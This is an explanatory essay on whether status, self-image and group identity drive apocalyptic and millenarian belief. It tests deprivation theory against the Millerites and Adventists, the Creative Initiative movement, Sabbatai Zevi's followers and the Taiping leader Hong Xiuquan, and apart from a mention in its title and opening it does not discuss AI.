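# Self-image, status and group identity as sources of apocalyptic and messianic belief, and what the historical cases say about the AI risk debate

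## What does it mean to say that status or identity drives belief in the end of the world?

Many religions and some political movements have taught that the present world will soon end in catastrophe, or that a deliverer is about to rescue people from it. Scholars have often explained such beliefs by what people gain from holding them. On this account, a flattering self-image, higher status or a place in a chosen group does more than argument or evidence to produce the belief. Historians and sociologists developed this explanation mainly by studying religious movements, including many that arose under colonial rule. Commentators have since applied it to secular alarms about resources and technology, and recently to people who expect artificial intelligence to destroy or save humanity.

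The statement that status or identity drives belief can mean several things, and a historical case that supports one may have no bearing on the others.

### The terms

An *apocalyptic narrative* is an account in which the present order will soon end in catastrophe. The word comes from the Greek *apokalypsis*, meaning revelation or disclosure, which opens the biblical Book of Revelation. The *Critical Dictionary of Apocalyptic and Millenarian Movements* records that the word's meaning later shifted from the disclosure of divine truth towards catastrophe itself, and that writers now use it for ends brought about by people or nature. In a religious example from the later twentieth century, the American evangelical author Hal Lindsey counted a biblical generation of about forty years from the founding of Israel in 1948 and suggested that God would take believers up to heaven around 1988, with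 seven years of tribulation to follow on earth. John J. Reilly (2001) recounts this in *The Long View*, a review of Stephen O'Leary's book *Arguing the Apocalypse*.

A *messianic narrative* is an account in which a person, group or event will soon deliver people from the present order. Sabbatai Zevi, a Jewish mystic of Smyrna, proclaimed himself Messiah in 1648 and won followers in most of the countries where Jews lived. The *Critical Dictionary* reserves the word "Messiah" for a redeemer figure, but a wider sense is useful for secular cases, in which people may expect a revolution or an invention to deliver them.

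A *millenarian movement* is a group organised around the expectation of an imminent, total and collective transformation of the world. A standard example is the followers of the preacher Thomas Müntzer, who joined the German peasants' revolt during the Reformation and tried to set up the Kingdom of God on earth. The definition is based on that of the historian Norman Cohn, quoted in the *Critical Dictionary*'s *Millenarianism in Ancient Judaism*. Cohn required the hoped-for salvation to be collective (enjoyed by the faithful as a group), terrestrial, imminent and total (bringing perfection, not just improvement). The sociologist Yonina Talmon (1968), in *Millenarism*, added that it must be final. Later scholars have loosened these conditions. *Millenarianism, Millennialism, Chiliasm, and Millenarism* (2021), from CenSAMM, a research centre on such movements, follows the religion scholar Catherine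 Wessinger, who allows salvation to take place in heaven as well as on earth and includes secular cases, such as groups that await help from extraterrestrials. As Svenungsson remarks in *Millenarianism*, usage varies so much that any exact definition is partly a matter of choice.

Most such movements in Talmon's survey expect a disaster and then redemption, though some expect only one of the two. Most also expect a redeemer. Only some people are redeemed. The members of the Judean Desert Sect, an ancient Jewish group, spoke of a war between the sons of light and the sons of darkness. Some movements limit redemption to one nation or race, while others admit anyone who repents. Either way, believers count themselves among the redeemed. The explanation by status and identity rests on this division, since a catastrophe that kills everybody alike offers nobody a place of honour.

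"Avertive" movements, one of Wessinger's types as listed by CenSAMM, are an exception. Their members think the right human response can still prevent the disaster. Such a movement can give its members a special role without having a chosen few, because they believe everyone's survival depends on other people heeding them.

People also use the word "apocalyptic" as an insult. Jones (2022), in *The Hazards of Studying Secular Apocalyptic Thought*, revives the philosopher Hans Blumenberg's complaint from the 1960s that critics who trace a modern idea to religious visions of the end often do so to discredit it, by tying it to beliefs that most people find bizarre. Jones adds that a text descended from religious apocalypse will probably contain images of catastrophe, but such images don't prove that descent, because the writer may have been reading about wars. Thomas Hobbes's picture of life without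 government is bleak, for example, but the sources he named for it all lie outside the apocalyptic tradition. Calling an account apocalyptic therefore describes what it predicts, not where it came from, why people believe it or whether it is true.

### Three motives

The *self-image motive* is the wish to see oneself as special, good, perceptive or needed. The *status motive* is the wish for respect, rank or influence among other people. The *group-identity motive* is the wish to belong to a group and to see it as distinct, worthy or chosen.

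Suppose a bookkeeper named Ruth joins a congregation that expects fire to destroy the cities within three years. On the train to work, she looks at the other passengers and thinks that she alone understands what is coming. This thought improves her self-image even if she never tells anyone. On Tuesdays she leads a study circle, and she looks forward to newcomers bringing her their questions. She enjoys the status, which depends on other people recognizing it. When the whole congregation sings, she is proud of them all as the remnant who will rebuild the earth. That pride comes from group identity, because she would feel it just as strongly if she had no special role in the congregation.

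The distinction matters because the motives can lead to different behaviour. If the congregation chose someone else to lead the study circle, Ruth's desire for status would give her a reason to leave, while her identity as a member of the group would give her a reason to stay. If half the city adopted her belief overnight, her standing as an early believer might rise, but she would take less private pleasure in knowing something others did not.

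In real people the three motives mix. Talmon describes scholars who saw millenarian movements as good for their members, and their account includes all three: believers feel assured of "being in on history", the movement creates new positions of rank, and members gain a new collective identity. Psychologists sometimes merge the motives on purpose. Kruglanski and colleagues (2022), in *Significance-Quest Theory*, describe a single desire to matter and to feel worthy in the eyes of people whose regard one seeks. They hold that this sense of worth comes from living up to values one usually shares with a group. A single motive may better describe how the wish feels from inside, but it loses the predictions we could make from separate motives about when Ruth would leave.

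*Making Violent Extremists*, which applies the same theory to political violence, also distinguishes the need to matter from the narrative that shows a person how to satisfy it, and both from the network of people who hold that narrative. Someone can have the need all his life without ever encountering the narrative or the network.

### Four claims

Saying that one of these motives drives belief may mean that it makes people join a movement, keeps them in it, makes leaders prophesy, or shapes the story they tell.

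The claim that status or identity leads people to join a movement is hard to test. A researcher would have to measure the motive before people met the movement, then compare those who joined with similar people who did not. Snow and Phillips (1980), in *The Lofland-Stark Conversion Model*, show the problem with relying on members' recollections instead. Snow spent a year and a half as a participant observer in the American branch of Nichiren Shoshu, a Buddhist movement that hoped to build a new civilisation by converting people one at a time. It was not a doomsday group, but the problem of evidence is the same. The two sociologists sampled 504 testimonies from the movement's newspaper. In 69 per cent of them, the member recalled some "spiritual" trouble from before joining, a category that included meaninglessness, powerlessness and a poor self-image. The average member recalled about three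 problems of all kinds.

This is weaker support for the self-image motive than it first appears, because Snow and Phillips had no comparison group. They found in a 1957 survey that troubles were also common among American adults in general. About 75 per cent reported problems in raising their children, and 19 per cent had at some time felt on the verge of a nervous breakdown. A more serious difficulty is that several members said they had noticed nothing wrong with their lives until they began to practise. One man had thought he was "pretty cool" and learned only by chanting that he had been a total loser.

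Converts reinterpret their past to fit their new belief, which *The Convert as a Social Type* (Snow and Machalek, 1983) calls biographical reconstruction. A convert's own account is therefore poor evidence of why he joined. Researchers often have little other evidence, because outside observers rarely record a conversion as it happens, as Warburg notes in *Theorising Conversion*. The best-known version of the claim that status or identity leads people to join is relative deprivation theory, which points to a felt gap between what people have and what they think they are due. Walker and Smith, in *Fifty Years of Relative Deprivation Research*, describe the theory as seductive after the event but less successful when tested directly.

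Ruth may stay in the movement for a different reason than the one that brought her in. Perhaps she joined because her sister asked her and stays because of the Tuesday circle. A researcher could test this by following members over time to see whether those with rank or close bonds keep believing longer than those without. The comparison would be most useful when the belief comes under strain, as it did in the small American group around Dorothy Martin after a predicted flood failed to arrive. Even a clear difference would not prove that rank sustains belief, since movements tend to give offices to the members who are already the most convinced.

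The order of events matters most when judging whether status drove a leader's belief. Talmon reports that many studies find leaders among a "frustrated secondary elite", such as the lower clergy of medieval Europe. To show that frustration was the motive, one needs to know what standing a man had lost before he first prophesied, what he could expect to gain by prophesying, and how many equally frustrated priests never prophesied. A leader's motive also doesn't establish his followers' motives, since they may follow an ambitious prophet for reasons that have nothing to do with ambition.

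The claim about the story is that the motive decides who is saved, who is to blame and what part the believers play. If it holds, groups in different positions should tell different stories, and a group whose position changes should revise its story. A flattering story proves little by itself, because believers often inherit it. The biblical Book of Daniel may have come from a scribal elite, according to the *Critical Dictionary*, but it soon had a popular readership, and later interpreters used it to predict the fall of the Roman Empire. People in very different positions used the same text, but they read it in new ways, and the motive may have influenced how they read it.

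### Confounds and rival explanations

Even careful evidence for any of these claims can mislead, because other things produce the same pattern. For example, low status may be a result of the belief. Talmon notes that once members of millenarian movements have rejected the social order, they commonly stop working, keep out of politics, refuse military service, cut themselves off from outsiders or move away together. A researcher who surveys them some years later will find people who are poor, isolated and little respected, and may mistake the effect for the cause. Only a record of their status before they adopted the belief would show which came first.

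Social ties may also explain why people join a movement. Of the 330 Nichiren Shoshu testimonies that gave enough detail, 270 (82 per cent) described recruitment by a friend or relative, and Snow and Phillips concluded that close bonds and intensive contact with members mattered far more than any prior state of mind. If people of low status happen to have more friends in a movement, low status will correlate with joining even if nobody joins to gain status. Social ties are harder to distinguish from the group-identity motive, but Ruth may follow her sister to a service out of affection and only later want to belong to a chosen people.

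The danger may also be real. Talmon writes that many outbreaks of millenarian belief came amid plagues, fires, droughts, slumps and wars. The poor usually have the least protection against such things, so poverty and the expectation of disaster could rise together even if a desire for status played no part. And people who warn of a real threat may earn respect for having seen it, in which case their status came from the warning.

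The rival explanations don't involve any of the three motives. The first is fear, because people under extreme anxiety find an outlet in a story about the end. The second is disaster, since people who have lived through one catastrophe may expect a greater one, reasonably or not. The third is sincere reading of scripture, in which a believer takes a sacred text to be true and works out what follows. The fourth is evidence, since a person may expect a catastrophe because the facts support it. Reilly remarks that after the atomic bomb everyone could believe in the apocalypse in one way or another.

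Outsiders easily underrate the scriptural explanation for such beliefs. William Miller, a farmer in upstate New York, used the numbers in the prophetic books to calculate that Christ would return in about 1843. Anyone who accepted his premises could follow the arithmetic. He and his colleagues answered their critics in print, and learned ministers of many denominations accepted his ideas or sympathised with them. According to Reilly's summary, O'Leary concluded that no single social or psychological cause explains all such movements, and that any account of them must start from the fact that apocalyptic argument persuades people.

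The movement around Sabbatai Zevi shows how a comparison can separate rival causes. The movement was just as strong, and in places stronger, in countries where Jews lived in comparative peace. This counts against historians' long-held assumption that it was produced by the massacres of Jews in Poland shortly before. Talmon attributes the movement mainly to doctrine, because the teachings of the mystic Isaac Luria had already spread through Jewish communities everywhere, and Luria's followers were expecting the Messiah when Zevi declared himself to be him.

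A sincere reader of Daniel may still have a motive, such as the pleasure of being the one who has understood it. Showing that he enjoys this does not show that he would have read the book differently otherwise. Talmon found only a low correlation between any single condition and the rise of a movement. She thought that even where all the favourable conditions were present, a good deal still depended on accident, such as whether there was a persuasive leader.

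## Do people join because they lack status?

For much of the twentieth century, sociologists assumed that people who expected the end of the world were people whose lives had gone badly. In 1929 the American theologian H. Richard Niebuhr called sects the "churches of the disinherited." According to the Encyclopedia of Religion and Society's *Deprivation Theory*, he thought that people without money or power needed religion most, because it made up for the success they lacked. Elmer Clark, who catalogued America's small sects, applied the idea to the Adventists, Christians who expected Christ to return soon. Graybill's *Millenarians and Money* quotes his 1949 verdict that Adventists were a distressed class who had given up on society and hoped that a cosmic disaster would destroy the "worldly" and raise "the saints" to the position they had failed to reach.

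Historians can check Clark's claim wherever somebody kept a list of members. But over the same decades, theorists changed what they meant by deprivation, and the later versions of the claim are much harder to check.

### From poverty to a felt gap

Norman Cohn's *The Pursuit of the Millennium* (1957), a study of medieval Europe, gives the best-known historical version of the argument that people join because they lack status. Cohn thought prophets attracted people who were poor and also had no settled place in society. A peasant with a strip of land, a village and a lord who owed him some customary protection could be very poor and never follow a prophet. But from the late eleventh century, population and trade grew quickly in Flanders and along the Rhine, and a growing number of people had no such place. They were landless labourers, beggars, journeymen outside the guilds, and weavers who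 lost their work when a distant market failed. They could see the new wealth of the towns but had no way to get any of it.

A plague, a famine or the call to a crusade might then unsettle them further. Some followed a prophet, often a former monk or minor cleric, who told them that God had chosen them to carry out the last great act of history. In Cohn's account, the prophet gave them a rank that no town would have given them. One of his examples is the crowd of shepherds and drifters who marched across France in 1251 behind a renegade monk known as the Master of Hungary.

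Much of the evidence that followers lacked status comes from chroniclers who were clergy and disliked the movements, so they had reason to describe the followers as a rabble. Cohn was also most interested in revolutionary movements among the poor. Studying those movements will mostly turn up poor followers, and it reveals little about whether better-off people elsewhere had similar hopes.

The anthropologist David Aberle restated the theory in 1962. He defined relative deprivation as having, or expecting to have, less than one can legitimately expect. Suppose two farmers each own twenty sheep. One has always owned twenty, as has everyone he knows, while the other owned two hundred until last year. Only the second is deprived in Aberle's sense. People can compare their situation with their own past, the future they foresee or somebody else's present. They can feel deprived of possessions,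 status, proper behaviour (when people no longer act as they should) or worth, meaning the regard others have for them as a kind of person. Aberle granted that researchers could not predict from a deprivation alone whether people would start a movement, or what sort it would be.

In 1964, the sociologist Charles Glock distinguished five kinds of deprivation and matched each to a type of religious group.

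| Kind of deprivation | What the person lacks | Group it tends to produce |
|---|---|---|
| Economic | Income and goods | Sect |
| Social | Prestige, power, respect | Church |
| Organismic | Physical or mental health | Healing movement |
| Ethical | A society that shares his values | Reform movement |
| Psychic | A sense of what life means | Cult |

Glock also thought he could predict how a group would develop from the kind of deprivation that gave rise to it. Only social deprivation is a lack of status in the ordinary sense, although lack of money often leads to lack of respect.

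Michael Barkun, a political scientist, emphasized shock in *Disaster and the Millennium* (1974). People rely on familiar surroundings to judge what is plausible. A single disaster seldom destroys those surroundings, because outside help arrives and the survivors rebuild. Several disasters in quick succession may destroy them, especially in an isolated rural district where everyone suffers the same losses. The survivors are then open to a prophet's explanation if a doctrine about the end is already circulating and a leader is there to apply it. On this view, a ruined landowner is as likely to join as his ruined tenant, because joining depends on how much people have lost, whatever their earlier status.

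### The Adventists in the census

The Millerites, followers of William Miller who expected Christ to return in 1843 or 1844, were long a favourite example for the theory. In 1927 the sociologist R. Harkness linked their success to the financial panic of 1837. The panic may have enlarged Miller's audience, but it cannot have produced his doctrine, because he had settled on 1843 as the date by 1822 and began preaching it in 1831.

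Linden, in *Millerism*, calls it a myth that the Millerites were desperately poor. Miller belonged to the broad middle class of New England, and the principal figure at the movement's first general conference, in 1840, was a clergyman from Harvard. The Millerites paid for newspapers, camp meetings and a huge tent, which very poor people could not have afforded. In the last weeks before the expected day, their leaders told them to stop donating because money would soon be useless, and some believers offered their money to anyone who wanted it.

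This proves that some Millerites had money, but not how many. Linden also argues that the leaders can't have represented the dispossessed because none of them held left-wing views, but this is a weak argument because plenty of poor people don't hold left-wing views. He concedes that many ordinary believers belonged to deprived groups. Yonina Talmon's *Millenarism* describes the typical movement as a tight core of leaders and ardent believers surrounded by a large following with no clear boundary, so evidence about the leaders may not hold for most followers.

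Better evidence comes from a subscription list for the *Review and Herald*, the paper of the Seventh-day Adventists, the largest denomination to come out of Miller's revival. The list covers 1858 to 1862 and has 632 names from Michigan, Indiana, Vermont and New Hampshire. It was in an old account book, where Ellen White, whose visions guided the Adventists, had pasted moral stories for her children over the names. Graybill, a historian who worked with her papers, noticed handwriting under the clippings, soaked the pages and scraped the clippings off.

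He found 100 of these subscribers in the 1860 federal census, 74 of them in Michigan. For each household he added up the real estate and personal property recorded in the census, and ranked the total against those of neighbours in the same township or village. Ranks were safer than averages, which a few rich men can distort. In Greenville, Michigan, for example, mean wealth was $2,136 and the median only $750. Fifty-eight of the 100 Adventist households ranked above their community's median and 42 below it, with some at the very top and some at the very bottom.

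Only slightly more than half of the Adventists were above the median. If they had been as rich as their neighbours, 58 or more of a random sample of 100 would still have fallen above it about one time in fifteen. The figures are therefore weak evidence that Adventists were richer than average, but much stronger evidence against Clark, who would have expected most of the households to fall well below the median.

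Their occupations show a similar pattern. Of the 100 heads of household, only five were labourers and 78 were farmers, compared with 31 per cent and 38 per cent in Michigan as a whole. The rest included eight skilled craftsmen, four physicians, a teacher, a tavern keeper and a mail carrier. These figures probably overstate the contrast somewhat, because Graybill counted only heads of household among the Adventists, while the state figures seem to cover everyone with an occupation, including young hired hands who did not yet head a household.

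The list included at least some poor people, even though a subscription cost two dollars a year, more than a labourer earned in a day. Richer believers paid for free copies, and at least 43 of the 632 received the paper free for six months or more. Somebody had written "Poor!" five times above the name of I. Cooledge of Gun Lake, Michigan.

A more serious worry is that Graybill did not find the other 532 subscribers. Poor Americans moved more often than prosperous ones, so someone who subscribed in 1858 and was still in the same place for the 1860 census was more likely to be well off. He tested for this bias in two ways. Seven of the people he found had subscribed only in 1860, so moving could not have kept him from finding them, and five of the seven ranked above the middle. Another sixteen had dropped the paper before 1860 without leaving town. If there was a bias, these sixteen should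 have been richer than the sample as a whole, but they divided evenly between the upper and lower halves. Neither test showed a bias, though both groups were too small to reveal a moderate one.

Another problem, for the theory and its critics equally, is that the census doesn't show what Adventists owned when they joined. It recorded what they owned in 1860, when some had held their beliefs for well over a decade. They might have grown richer in that time through thrift and hard work, both of which Ellen White encouraged. In 1861 she rebuked one member for being "too easy and negligent" in worldly matters and expecting God to do what God had left to him.

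The Adventist Sabbath may also explain why so few labourers joined, since Adventists would not work on Saturdays. A believer in Wisconsin wrote in 1859 that employers with a choice preferred not to hire Sabbath-keepers, and that some had even thought of starving them into giving way. A labourer who joined therefore risked his wages, while a farmer who owned his land did not. The poor might have wanted what Adventism offered at least as much as farmers did, but joined less often because they could not afford to lose work.

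Graybill did find status deprivation among these Adventists, but he placed it after conversion. Once a man joined, he no longer received the respect he thought his character and achievements deserved, and his neighbours ridiculed him for his odd Sabbath and for expecting the end of the world. The hymns and personal testimonies of the period often express a keen sense of alienation from society. The converts were respectable farmers who felt alienated after they joined, though someone who read the hymns without the census might think alienation had led them to join. Status could still be a motive for staying, because people who have lost their neighbours' esteem may come to depend on that of fellow believers.

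The same church has attracted poor people elsewhere. Early in the twentieth century, Adventist missionaries won converts among the Aymara Indians of southern Peru, whose land local mestizos had been seizing. Graybill thinks the teaching about the end of the world was not the main attraction. The missionaries ran a school and a medical dispensary, and learning Spanish helped the Aymara defend themselves.

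### An affluent sect in Palo Alto

Creative Initiative, a movement based in Palo Alto, California, is a harder case for the theory because its members were clearly successful. *Saving the Earth* (Gelber and Cook, 1990) reconstructs the movement's history from about 100,000 pages of papers, dozens of interviews and more than 400 questionnaires.

The movement started as a Bible study group. In 1946 Harry Rathbun, a law professor at Stanford University, and his wife Emilia took over the work of their teacher, a Canadian scholar who led seminars on the life of Jesus. In 1962 Emilia had a religious experience, which she understood as a call to practise "the personal religion of Jesus" in a new way. She gathered ten women, and the group they formed became a separate religion.

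The movement's members believed that humanity would destroy itself unless it evolved into a cooperative species, and that they were the link between the old human race and the new one. One course aimed to have a thousand people "deconditioned" and totally committed by 2000. Members believed they would find out what to do next once the thousand were ready. Harry explained in a letter that they did not wait for a messiah because every member was one. The movement's story was both apocalyptic and messianic. It was also avertive, since the right human response could still prevent the disaster.

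About 300 people took part in 1965 and 1,864 in 1975. In 1982 the leaders launched Beyond War, a secular campaign against war in the nuclear age, and a year later they suspended all the religious work to concentrate on it. Beyond War's newsletter soon had 18,000 subscribers.

The long-standing members who filled in the questionnaires in 1986 were an elite. Fewer than 6 per cent of the men and 18 per cent of the women lacked a college degree. More than half the men had an advanced degree, and a fifth had a doctorate or a medical degree. Forty per cent of the men had graduated from Stanford, Berkeley or an Ivy League university. Members' average family income was around $70,000, when the median American family had a little under $30,000. Only ten of the members' families reported less than $29,000. On average, the women had joined at 33 and the men at 37, and almost half of those joining had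 two children. Gelber and Cook conclude that these people "dramatically belie the facile assumption" that new religions attract marginal people who suffer from relative deprivation.

They acknowledge the sample's weaknesses. They reached only people still active in 1986, and members who felt less successful may not have returned their forms. The movement distributed the forms itself, and nobody knows how many it gave out. The incomes, like the Adventists' property, date from years after most people joined. Yet scattered records from the 1960s and 1970s show the same kind of people. Information cards from 1964 cover eleven couples, and all but one of the men had a degree or a job in science or engineering.

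The movement also chose its recruits. Harry wanted business leaders, professors, doctors and lawyers because he believed a "creative minority" could change society from the top. Members recruited mainly by inviting friends, colleagues and the parents of their children's friends to dinner, and a 1967 memo stated that there was "no excuse" for not getting ten people to their homes. If engineers mostly invite other engineers, the movement will fill with engineers even if it would appeal equally to other people. This makes the case weaker evidence of who wants such a belief, but it still shows that people can join without being poor or low in status. The pattern is not unique to California, since the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo also drew educated recruits.

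When members explained what they had gained, they most often talked about other people. Many described joining as "coming home". One woman recalled that when someone fell ill, others brought meals, looked after the children and cleaned the house. Nearly everyone who answered the questionnaire said the movement had improved or even saved their marriage. Members also spoke of purpose, and one called it "wonderful to have a mission in life". When former members were asked in 1979 why they had joined, they said they had been at turning points and wanted support and acceptance.

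Most of this testimony comes from people who stayed, and studies of conversion have found that believers tend to reinterpret their past. Taken at face value, the testimony fits the group-identity and self-image motives better than a wish for higher social rank. Gelber and Cook say that exclusiveness was one of the movement's main attractions and made members feel special. Believing that they are in the vanguard of human evolution can flatter even people who already have a doctorate and a house in the hills.

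Status did matter within the movement, particularly for women. Almost 60 per cent of the women had no outside job when they joined. Many were college graduates who had grown up expecting to be only wives and mothers. The movement taught them that women had almost always been the first to understand new ideas. They gave speeches, taught courses and led groups. One member remembered that people "vied for the leadership and the status that went with it". Gelber and Cook think that women whom the leaders passed over took it especially hard because they had few other sources of affirmation.

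A defender of relative deprivation could therefore cite these women as a good example, because they were educated like professionals but had much less public recognition, and the movement offered them some. But it also pressed women with jobs to give them up, warned young mothers against seeking prestige in business, and planned for men to take over the leadership eventually. If its women wanted the kind of standing their husbands had, the movement was unlikely to provide it. They may instead have wanted to feel that the lives they already led were important, which is closer to a self-image motive.

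Another reason for doubt is that some members joined before they learned the doctrine. The movement warned the public about catastrophe, but for up to three years it kept newcomers from knowing that it was a religion. One man took part for two years before he understood this, and by then he liked the group enough to put up with it. The belief that he belonged to a collective messiah cannot have drawn him in, since he hadn't yet heard of it. The founding followed a similar sequence. *Sequoia Seminar* (Gelber, 1990) recounts that the Rathbuns had imagined a sect-like community as early as 1945, and that Emilia's vision ratified changes that had been building up for years. Her earliest followers were already her friends and fellow students when the new religion began.

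### Sabbatai Zevi's merchants

The movement around Sabbatai Zevi was far larger than either of these. His first claim to be the Messiah, in 1648, had little effect. After he declared himself again in May 1665, belief in him spread through most of the Jewish world within about a year. Gershom Scholem, the historian of Jewish mysticism who wrote the standard biography of Zevi, argued that class could not explain its spread, because both rich and poor believed. Abraham Pereira, one of the wealthiest Jewish merchants of Amsterdam, offered Zevi his fortune.

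The biblical scholar Stephen Cook cites the movement as evidence against deprivation theory. *You Don't Have to be Deprived, Suffering or Alienated* (Godfrey, 2015) summarises his argument. Cook lists burghers, elders, wealthy merchants and rabbinic scholars among the followers, and holds that the least poor and least persecuted groups took the lead in spreading the belief. Merchants and rabbis wrote most of the surviving letters, so they probably look more prominent than they were, but that bias can't explain why there were believers among them at all. A merchant who closes his business to await the journey to Jerusalem gives up a position that many people would envy.

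Group identity, rather than personal status, is a reasonable explanation of why the message appealed to Jews of every class. All Jews could be considered deprived, however rich. Even Pereira belonged to a people in exile, whose rights depended on the goodwill of Christian or Muslim rulers, and the Messiah would restore the whole nation's rank. But exile can't explain the timing, because it had lasted for sixteen centuries when the great outbreak came in 1665. Barkun's theory of disaster doesn't help much either, because the movement was just as strong where Jews had lived in comparative peace.

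Zevi's movement is one of ten cases on Cook's list. Another is the Catholic Apostolic Church in nineteenth-century Britain, whose members were mostly middle and upper class. One of its "apostles", Henry Drummond, was a member of Parliament and one of the richest people in England. The Franciscan Spirituals, medieval friars who revived the hope of an earthly millennium, came largely from noble and merchant families. They had given up great wealth, so an observer who met them only as friars would have counted them among the poor. Cook also includes the Brethren of the Free Spirit, a loose medieval movement that attracted what he calls "idle women from the elite of urban society". Like the housewives of Palo Alto, these women had money and time but few public roles.

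Cook chose his examples because they contradict the theory, so they don't show how common such movements are. There could be ten poor groups for every prosperous one. His examples refute the claim that people must lack wealth or rank to join, but people who lack them could still be more likely to join.

### Can a broader idea of deprivation save the theory?

Supporters of the theory can reply to all these cases that income and education measure what people have, not what they think they are due. EBSCO's *Relative deprivation theory* describes relative deprivation as "not an objective state of affairs", because it depends on how people perceive their situation. A Stanford graduate with $70,000 a year may feel deprived while a shepherd does not. Gelber and Cook therefore go too far when they treat their figures on income and education as a refutation of *relative* deprivation, since the figures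 rule out only poverty.

Relative deprivation is a useful idea in the study of political revolt. According to the encyclopedia article *Relative Deprivation*, studies have persistently found that revolts are typically started by groups whose conditions are improving. Expectations that rise faster than incomes could explain this, whereas misery would not. The article adds that scholars still disagree about what people must be deprived of, and in comparison with whom.

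Until a researcher settles those questions in advance, the theory can fit almost any member. Aberle's four kinds of lack and three kinds of comparison make twelve combinations, and few people would report none of them in an interview. Wilson (1963), in *Millennialism in Comparative Perspective*, wanted to widen the definition further. He saw no reason to require that the expectation be "legitimate", since people can be just as frustrated by failing to get something they had no realistic hope of getting. He also suggested that people who are rising in the world may need reassurance about their new abundance and may turn to another kind of sect for it. Each suggestion is plausible, but together they let a theorist explain a convert who has lost money, one who has gained it and one who has only wished for it. Wilson said that such hypotheses would remain speculation until scholars knew more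 about how groups select their members.

Psychic deprivation is an even looser concept. Graybill found that the Adventists he studied were not poor, but he supposed that people who changed their lives so radically must have been unhappy about something, and that the source might be psychic, religious or moral. He acknowledged that his study had no evidence of what it was. This reasoning risks being circular, because the only evidence that someone lacked meaning may be that he joined a group that offered it.

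Asking members directly does not solve the problem, because the movement may have taught them the answer. One Creative Initiative pamphlet sought people who had a good job, a nice house, a marriage and children but "know that something important is lacking". A member who later said the same of her own comfortable life may have been repeating the pamphlet. EBSCO notes that leaders of what anthropologists call revitalization movements sometimes do something similar by dramatising the differences between their followers and a dominant group. In such cases the preaching creates or increases the sense of deprivation that is supposed to explain why people listened to it.

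Glock's version can be tested, because it predicts which kind of deprivation produces which kind of group. Creative Initiative fits it badly. Economic deprivation should produce sects, but this sect's members were rich. The movement was first a study group, then a sect, then a peace campaign, and many members stayed through the last change with no obvious change in what they lacked. The mismatch is not decisive, because sociologists define "sect" in different ways. Gelber and Cook define it by how much a group demands of its members and how sharply it sets them apart from society. The Encyclopedia of Religion and Society reports a broader criticism, made since the 1970s, that class is only one of many influences on religious commitment and that the theory left out social networks entirely. Networks could explain why a movement's members resemble one another, whether they are rich or poor.

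Relative deprivation can still be tested in principle. A researcher would have to measure the gap before people met the movement, specify the comparison in advance, and include people who received the same invitation and turned it down. Their answers matter because everybody lacks something. On 21 March 1965 the women of Creative Initiative presented their ideas to a full thousand-seat auditorium at a junior college. Most of the audience evidently did not join, since the whole movement had about 300 participants that year. Nobody asked the women who did not join whether they, too, felt that something important was lacking.

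## What do prophets and leaders gain?

Successful prophets usually gain authority. People who once had no say over anyone now tell others what scripture means, give orders and hand out places in the coming kingdom. The status motive therefore looks more plausible for leaders than for ordinary members. But gaining authority doesn't prove that they were seeking it, just as the respect doctors gain from their work doesn't prove that they chose medicine for it.

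### Authority that has to be proved

Weber (1922), in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, distinguished three grounds on which people accept someone's right to command. Legal authority comes from rules and offices, and traditional authority from long custom. *Charismatic authority* comes from the belief that a person has exceptional powers, often a gift from God, that ordinary people cannot have. Weber was concerned with how followers regarded their leader, not with whether the gift was real. He counted Joseph Smith, the founder of Mormonism, as a probable example, though he allowed that Smith might have been a sophisticated swindler.

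On this definition, charismatic authority is a kind of status. *Charisma disenchanted* (2013) argues that it comes more from followers' recognition than from the leader's magnetism. But according to Weber, no prophet has ever thought that his gift depended on the masses' opinion of him, and prophets consider it the masses' duty to recognise that gift. A prophet can therefore depend on other people's regard without believing that he does.

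This kind of rank comes with no salary, fixed office or line of promotion. The leader has to keep renewing it, whereas a bishop can keep his office even if he preaches badly for thirty years. Followers expect a sign, originally a miracle. If the leader fails for long, and especially if his followers get no benefit from following him, his authority will probably disappear.

Charismatic authority is also open to people who have no hope of inheriting or being appointed to a position. This alone could explain why so many prophets start with low status. A bishop who hears a voice can put its message into a sermon and people will listen because he is a bishop, but a servant has to tell them where the message came from before they will listen. We would therefore remember only the servant as a prophet, even if ambition played no part.

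### Hong Xiuquan

The life of Hong Xiuquan (1814–64) fits the status explanation unusually well. He led the Taiping, a movement that rebelled against China's Qing dynasty in 1850 and made Nanjing its capital. Much of what historians know about his youth comes from an account by the missionary Theodore Hamberg, reprinted in *The Chinese and Japanese Repository* in 1863. Hamberg's informant was Hong Rengan, Hong Xiuquan's cousin and one of his first converts.

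Hong's family grew rice in a village about thirty miles from Canton. He was a gifted pupil. Several teachers refused payment, relatives shared their clothes with him, and everybody expected him to pass the civil service examinations, which led to government office and would bring honour to them all. He first sat them at about sixteen. He did well in the district round every time, but never won even the lowest degree. In 1837, after his third failure, he was so ill that two men had to carry him home in a sedan chair. He told his parents, "I shall never attain a name that may reflect its lustre upon you."

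Hong had visions for about forty days. In them, an old man with a golden beard complained that humanity had forgotten him, gave Hong a sword and a seal, and sent him to exterminate demons. The old man also rebuked Confucius, whose teachings exam candidates had to master, until Confucius admitted his guilt. Hong leapt around his room fighting demons and said he was the rightful Emperor of China, and people in the district called him the madman.

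These visions seem connected to the examinations. The examiners had rejected Hong, and he dreamed that heaven had promoted him above them all. He did not act on the dream at first. He recovered, went back to teaching and sat the examinations again. According to Kilcourse's *Son of God, Brother of Jesus*, he failed for a fourth time in 1843 and then turned to a Christian work he had picked up in Canton in 1836. He now took the old man in his visions to be God, and a middle-aged man who had helped him fight the demons to be Jesus.

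In the work, the Chinese convert Liang Fa mocked scholars who prayed to idols for success in the examinations, a passage that Kikuchi thinks affected Hong personally. Hong also found his own name in the text. It contained the character *quan*, meaning "whole", so where a psalm described a voice going out to the whole world, he could read "the world of Quan".

At first Hong lost what little standing he had because of his new belief. He and his earliest converts took the tablets of Confucius out of their schoolrooms, and by 1844 they had lost their teaching posts. One friend thought Hong's illness had come back and had someone walk him home. Hong set off for the neighbouring province of Guangxi to preach, and on a second journey there in 1847 robbers took his baggage. When he arrived, he learned that his friend Feng Yunshan had stayed behind after the first journey and built a congregation,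 which soon had more than two thousand members. Hong could not have counted on such a following in 1843.

Hong Xiuquan took the title of Heavenly King in 1851 and defended it for the rest of his life. Ten years later, the British missionary Joseph Edkins sent him a paper arguing that God has no body, and Hong corrected it in red ink (Kilcourse 2020, *Instructing the Heavenly King*). Where Edkins called the description of God on his throne "figurative", Hong wrote "real", and he struck out "only" where the paper called Jesus God's only-begotten son. If God had no visible form, Hong could not have seen him or been appointed king by him. Kilcourse concludes that Hong was protecting both his view of the world and his authority. This explains well what Hong stood to lose, but he would have made the same corrections if he sincerely remembered seeing God.

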